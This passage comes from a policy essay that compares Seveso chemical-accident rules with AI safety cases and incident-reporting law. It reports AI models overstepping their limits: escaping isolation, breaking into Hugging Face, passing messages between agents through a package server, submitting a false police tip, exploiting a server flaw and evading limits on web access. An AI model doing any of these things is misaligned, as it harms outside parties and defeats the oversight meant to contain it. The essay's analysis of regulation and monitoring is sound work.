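In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan accept that safety cases could help but argue that AI researchers have adopted the term without much of the method. Most AI safety cases focus on whether a finished model is safe to release. In aviation, they point out, an engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and crash-free tests are only part of the evidence. An AI developer should likewise record, for example, why it kept or removed data on biological weapons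 before training. Otherwise the safety case risks becoming "paper safety", a document that approves a decision the company has already made. They also criticise one published cybersecurity sketch for linking a claim directly to its evidence without arguing how the evidence supports it.

Article 10 of Seveso covers design and construction as well as operation, which is closer to the critics' position. Buhl and colleagues mention that safety cases can also inform development decisions, but their main example is the decision to release a model. A law that required safety cases only for release would introduce them when changing the model is most expensive.

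OpenAI has since taken up the idea for training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method based on trial and reward. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. In November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the company's safeguards for each stage from training to release. A model must pass a safety review before staff can use it outside research, and again before release. The review covers both the model and its safeguards, and the company may stop training or withhold a model if the evidence falls short, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*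 (2026). A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees these decisions. OpenAI's reviews are closer in timing to Seveso's than the Code's are, but OpenAI supplies the evidence, judges it and decides whether to proceed.

### Can anyone report on unknown hazards?

The main objection to safety reports for AI is that nobody can list all the hazards. Chemists know how petrol burns, and past accidents have shown most of the ways a depot can fail. Developers discover some of a model's abilities only after training it, and cannot predict everything it will do with them. Feakins, Habli and Morgan add that there is no agreement on which hazardous events an AI safety case should cover, or on who should decide. A developer could therefore complete every part of a safety report and still express unfounded confidence that its model is safe.

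An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 supports the objection. During an internal cybersecurity test, its models got past controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. 日本時事新聞 reports that they wrote files to an internal server for software packages and used it as a message board for agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another. They also reached the internet through it. A safety report written a month earlier might well have treated that server as ordinary infrastructure.

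More testing would help only up to a point. If a developer runs n independent tests without a failure, it can be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n (from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for a small failure rate p). Showing that a model fails less than once in ten million uses would therefore take about 30 million tests without a failure, all resembling real use. Chemical engineers cannot test a tank that often either, so they multiply the failure rates of separate safeguards, as in the depot example. Suppose an AI company has three safeguards against misuse: training the model to refuse, a filter on its answers, and monitoring of accounts. If each misses one harmful request in a hundred and they fail independently, all three would miss one in a million. They may not fail independently, because someone who finds a good way to disguise a request may get past all three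 at once.

Chemical companies understand their plants less well than the objection implies. ICMESA was wrong about the temperature at which its reactor became dangerous, and France did not require upper-tier operators to report what their burning products would give off until after the Lubrizol fire. Still, a chemist can measure a decomposition temperature once and rely on the result, whereas a model's behaviour may change with its next round of training.

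Supporters of safety cases reply that the burden of proof falls on the developer. If the developer cannot establish what its model might do, it must either stop or find safeguards that do not depend on predicting the model. The wall around a fuel depot's tank is such a safeguard, because it is meant to hold spilled petrol whatever caused the spill. OpenAI follows the same logic during research, relying mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not yet trust a model's training alone to prevent harm.

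An outsider can test safeguards of this kind. On 20 September 2026, another OpenAI model reached an outside chatbot through a configuration error. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the work. OpenAI now reports that it can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. An inspector could check that figure by giving the order and timing how long the model takes to stop, without knowing what the model might do next.

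Seveso's rules would still need adjusting for this reply to work. The authority has to find a serious deficiency before closing a site on safety grounds, and a regulator that does not know the hazards either may struggle to identify what is missing. A law for AI would therefore have to treat inadequate evidence as a serious deficiency in itself. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of systems with much more dangerous capabilities, so the rule could amount to a ban on those systems until someone does.

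## Accident notification, for plants and for AI models

Accidents reveal hazards that safety reports have missed, as the Lubrizol fire did. To collect these lessons, Seveso III requires the operator to inform the competent authority of a major accident. The member state must then report the accident to the European Commission if it meets certain criteria.

### From the operator to the Commission

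Under Article 16, the operator must inform the authority "as soon as practicable" after a major accident. The operator must describe the circumstances, the substances involved, the emergency measures it took, and any data that help assess the effects on people, property and the environment, as this information becomes available. It must also explain how it will prevent a repeat, and correct its account if the investigation turns up new facts. The directive sets no deadline in hours, but the operator cannot wait to understand the accident before reporting it.

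The authority then investigates the technical, organisational and managerial causes of the accident, makes sure that the operator takes remedial action, and informs the people who may be affected. At Seveso in 1976, people were informed late.

In the second step, under Article 18, the member state has up to a year to report the accident to the Commission. It may hold back its analysis for longer if publishing it could affect a court case. The member state must report any major accident that meets at least one of the European Union's *Criteria for the notification of a major accident to the Commission* (2012), which form Annex VI of the directive.

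| Criterion | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Quantity of substance | A fire, explosion or release involving at least 5% of the upper-tier threshold |
| Deaths and injuries | One death, or a hospital stay of at least 24 hours for six people on the site or one person outside it |
| Homes | Damage that makes a home outside the site unusable |
| Evacuation or confinement indoors | More than 2 hours, and at least 500 person-hours |
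| Loss of water, electricity, gas or telephone | More than 2 hours, and at least 1,000 person-hours |
| Environment | For example, lasting damage to 0.5 hectares of protected habitat or 10 km of river |
| Property | €2 million on the site or €500,000 outside it |
| Cross-border harm | Any effects in another country |

Person-hours are the number of people multiplied by the hours, so evacuating 100 people for five hours is enough. Unlike the other criteria, the one on quantity does not depend on harm. Five per cent of the upper-tier threshold is 1.25 tonnes for chlorine and 50 grams for dioxins such as TCDD. A 1.25-tonne chlorine leak that seriously endangers a town counts even if the wind carries the gas away from everyone.

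Under a weaker clause at the end of Annex VI, member states "should" also report accidents and near misses that fall below these thresholds if they consider them of particular technical interest for prevention. Article 16 requires operators to report only major accidents, so the authority may never hear of a near miss unless national law obliges the operator to report it or an inspector finds it.

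Member states file their reports in eMARS, a database run by the Commission's Joint Research Centre. The database must contain a description of each accident and its immediate effects, the emergency measures, an analysis of the causes, the lessons learned and the steps needed to prevent a recurrence. The Commission circulates this information to the national authorities and publishes the non-confidential part, so the operator of a fuel depot can learn from a tank failure in another country.

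Article 12 also requires two emergency plans for each upper-tier site. The operator writes an internal plan for the site, in consultation with its staff, and public authorities write an external plan for the surrounding area within two years of receiving the operator's information. Both must review and test their plans at least every three years. They must put the plans into effect when a major accident happens or when an uncontrolled event could reasonably be expected to lead to one. The authority can waive the external plan if it gives its reasons, for example that no accident could have effects outside the site.

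### Incident reporting in AI law

The AI Act has its own version of the operator's duty. Under Article 55, providers of models with systemic risk must keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures. An incident is serious if an AI system directly or indirectly causes one of the following:

- a death or serious harm to a person's health
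- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The Code of Practice adds reporting deadlines for its signatories. California's SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

| Rule | Incident | First report due |
|---|---|---|
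| Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Code of Practice | Death | 10 days |
| Code of Practice | Other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours |

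Under the Code, a company must update its report on an unresolved incident at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Article 16 similarly lets the operator start with a brief notice and add to it.

The AI laws' thresholds for harm are mostly higher or vaguer than Seveso's. Suppose hackers use a model to cut off electricity to 10,000 people for three hours. That is 30,000 person-hours, 30 times the figure in Annex VI, but the AI Act might not count it as a serious incident because the power came back, so the disruption was not irreversible. SB 53 is narrower still, covering stolen weights or a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured, and other harm only if it results from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage.

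The Code and SB 53 both cover some events in which nobody is hurt. The Code counts a model copying its own weights out of the company as a cybersecurity breach. SB 53 covers a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. These provisions are closer to Annex VI's quantity criterion, since they apply when something dangerous escapes or a control fails.

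The AI deadlines also start at a different point. Under Article 16, time runs from the accident, and a chemical operator usually notices an explosion at once. Under the Code, it runs from when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, and under SB 53, from when the developer discovers the incident. A company that rarely checks its logs can therefore report an incident months after it happened without missing a deadline.

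### Two proposals for reporting AI incidents

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied incident reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They did not study Seveso or major chemical hazards, and they mention the chemical industry only as one of several that collect reports of near misses. They used the nine industries and research on AI governance to identify seven choices that the designer of a reporting system has to make. The Seveso rules are easy to describe in terms of these choices.

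| Dimension | Options in Wei and Heim | Seveso III |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Safety learning or accountability | Both |
| Who reports to whom | Users, victims, third parties, companies, employees, governments | Operator to authority, member state to Commission |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Safety |
| Level of risk | Hazards, situations, near misses or harm events | Major accidents, and selected near misses |
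| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Mandatory for major accidents, discretionary for near misses |
| Anonymity of the reporter | Open, confidential or anonymous | Authorities know the operator, and the public sees only non-confidential data |
| Action afterwards | Information sharing, disclosure, audit or regulatory action | All four |

The first choice, between learning and accountability, is the most difficult. Wei and Heim find that few systems pursue both, because people who fear a fine are less willing to report their mistakes. Seveso partly separates the two, since the national authority enforces the law and the Commission collects the lessons. But operators still report first to the national authority, which can close their plants.

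American aviation separates safety reporting from enforcement more completely. Pilots and other staff report safety problems to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. NASA removes the names, and with some exceptions the aviation regulator cannot use the reports to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. The railways copied it, but only 23 of about 800 companies took part. Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would be more willing to take part, because they compete fiercely and already guard information about their models.

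Mandatory reporting avoids this problem but depends on precise definitions. Some American states exempted thefts of encrypted data from their breach-notification laws, and companies did not report such thefts even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 per cent, according to a study that Wei and Heim cite. AI developers could similarly use the word "irreversible" in the AI Act to avoid reporting incidents.

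The second proposal tries to settle the definition of an incident in advance. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats to national security* (Ortega, 2025) would require each developer to write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier model. This is a kind of safety case, arguing that the model does not pose unacceptable risks such as large cyberattacks, biological weapons or a loss of control. Any event that weakens a claim in the document would count as an incident. For example, if a developer has claimed that its model cannot help a non-expert attack the electricity grid, and then finds someone using it to learn how to attack a substation, it would have to report this even if the attack fails.

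The developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering the incident. The agency could coordinate an emergency response, investigate the cause, and require all relevant developers to improve their safeguards. Ortega bases the deadline on American rules for nuclear plants, which allow between one and 24 hours, and for laboratories that work with genetically engineered organisms. He also cites a nuclear operator that had to report going eight hours without a working secondary containment, although there was no sign of a meltdown. He does not use Seveso as a precedent, and its near-miss clause is weaker than this nuclear rule.

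Under this proposal, a developer could avoid reports by claiming as little as possible. Ortega suggests that the agency review each case before release and require certain broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. That would help, but the agency would need enough expertise to notice what a developer has left out. The proposal covers only publicly deployed systems and does not specify how hard developers must look for incidents.

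### Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was testing its model Claude Haiku 4.5 by having it invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site that collects information about unsolved murders. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reported that Claude filled in and submitted the form for a real case, writing "I may have information regarding this case". According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, who learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October.

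Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published two days later, grouped such behaviour into four categories. Claude had submitted sensitive forms, exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions to reach data behind a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its web access. Some cases involved websites of US government agencies. Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal. It notified the White House and each agency involved, and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

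Annex VI's harm criteria would not have covered the false tip, because nobody was hurt, nothing was damaged and no service stopped. Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 would have required a report. Ortega's rule probably would not have applied, since the incident happened in an internal test and a single false tip hardly weakens a claim about national security. The cross-border criterion has no minimum size, so an AI version could cover a false tip to a foreign police force, but it would also cover a great many trivial events.

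The tip was a near miss, however. A detective could have spent days on it or come to suspect the wrong person, but a spam filter that Anthropic did not control prevented this. Engineers would also want to know why the model treated a real form as an exercise. Seveso's near-miss clause would therefore allow a national authority to report such a case to the Commission, but it would not have required Anthropic to tell the authority about it.

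A more reliable rule would adapt the criterion on quantity and require developers to report whenever a model takes an unauthorised action on a system outside the company, even if the action causes no damage. This rule would have covered the false tip, but it would also produce many reports of little value, and Wei and Heim warn that a low threshold can overwhelm a reporting system. The regulator could ask for an individual report when a model submits false information or breaks into a server, and a periodic summary of minor cases such as the link shorteners.

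A short reporting deadline would have made little difference. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), drawing on a local television report, dates Anthropic's discovery of the tip in its own logs to 28 September. On that timeline, 72 of the 81 days passed before the company knew, so Ortega's 24-hour limit would have saved eight days. If the company had been required to check its test logs every week and report within a day, the police would have known by 26 July.

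### The accident record from 2019 to 2022

The Seveso rules covered 11,059 sites in 2022, about 43 per cent of them upper-tier. The European Commission's *Seveso III Implementation Report* (2025) puts the number of major accidents from 2019 to 2022 at just under 22 a year, or about one for every 500 years of a site's operation. That accident figure seems too high, because the Commission's full report, *Implementation and Efficient Functioning of Directive 2012/18/EU* (2025), counts 87 published events in eMARS (21.75 a year), of which only 62 were major accidents. Another 24 were near misses and one was neither. The 62 accidents come to 15.5 a year, or about one for every 700 years of a site's operation.

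Even that figure is provisional, because reports typically take six months to two years to reach the database, which held 16 major accidents each for 2019 and 2020, 24 for 2021 and only six for 2022. The number of deaths is also uncertain, because the report's text gives 40, all but one on site, while the yearly figures in its chart add up to 24.

Authorities carried out most of their duties but not all of them:

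- **Inspections.** They inspected 65 per cent of upper-tier sites at least once a year, down from 69 per cent in the previous period. The rest followed the hazard-based schedules that the directive allows. The share of lower-tier sites inspected at least every three years rose from 65 to 86 per cent.
- **Emergency plans.** By 2022, 96 per cent of upper-tier sites had an external plan or permission to do without one, but authorities had not tested 21 per cent of the existing plans in the past three years. They mostly blamed the pandemic, and some cited a lack of staff or money.
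- **Public information.** The required information was permanently available for 96 per cent of all sites. People living near 96 per cent of upper-tier sites received safety instructions, up from 91 per cent.

Nine member states used their power of prohibition to close 67 sites, 0.6 per cent of the total, because of seriously deficient safety measures.

The European Commission regards the accident data as evidence that the directive contributes significantly to keeping major accidents rare. But it has no comparable group of sites without the directive, and better equipment, pressure from insurers or national laws could also have prevented accidents. Comparisons over time are also weak evidence. The 79 major accidents from 2006 to 2008 average about 26 a year, but the United Kingdom, which had about 8 per cent of the sites in 2018, was still an EU member then. The pandemic may also have changed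 how much some plants produced.

Researchers could compare sites just above a Seveso threshold with similar sites just below it. They would need accident records from the smaller sites, which do not have to report under the directive.

### Fewer companies, fewer accidents to learn from

The same evaluation would be far harder for frontier AI. If ten developers had major accidents at the Seveso rate of one per 700 site-years, together they would have one every 70 years. A company is not equivalent to a chemical site, and the rate for AI could be much higher. But even at ten times the Seveso rate, they would have one every seven years and would replace their models many times between accidents.

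A few years without a major accident would also be weak evidence of safety. If ten companies went four years without one, the 3/n rule for tests without a failure would give 3/40, so the true rate could still be as high as 7.5 per cent per company per year. The Seveso rate is about 0.14 per cent. A regulator could not tell whether the AI industry was as safe as Europe's chemical sites or 50 times more dangerous.

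Even with few AI companies, everyday harms such as fraud and bad medical advice can produce many cases to learn from, because hundreds of millions of people use the same few models. Regulators would learn less from these cases about rare disasters, such as a model escaping its developer's control.

Near misses are more promising for that purpose. Wei and Heim cite an estimate from healthcare that near misses occur up to 300 times as often as harmful events. At that ratio, the ten developers with one major accident every 70 years would have about four near misses a year. But few near misses have been reported under Seveso's own near-miss clause. For 2019 to 2022, eMARS contains 24 near misses and 62 major accidents, partly because member states send in only the near misses they find technically interesting. Chemical regulators can manage with so few because they also have the major accidents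 to study. An AI regulator with no major accidents to study would depend almost entirely on near misses, so the law would need to require developers to report them.
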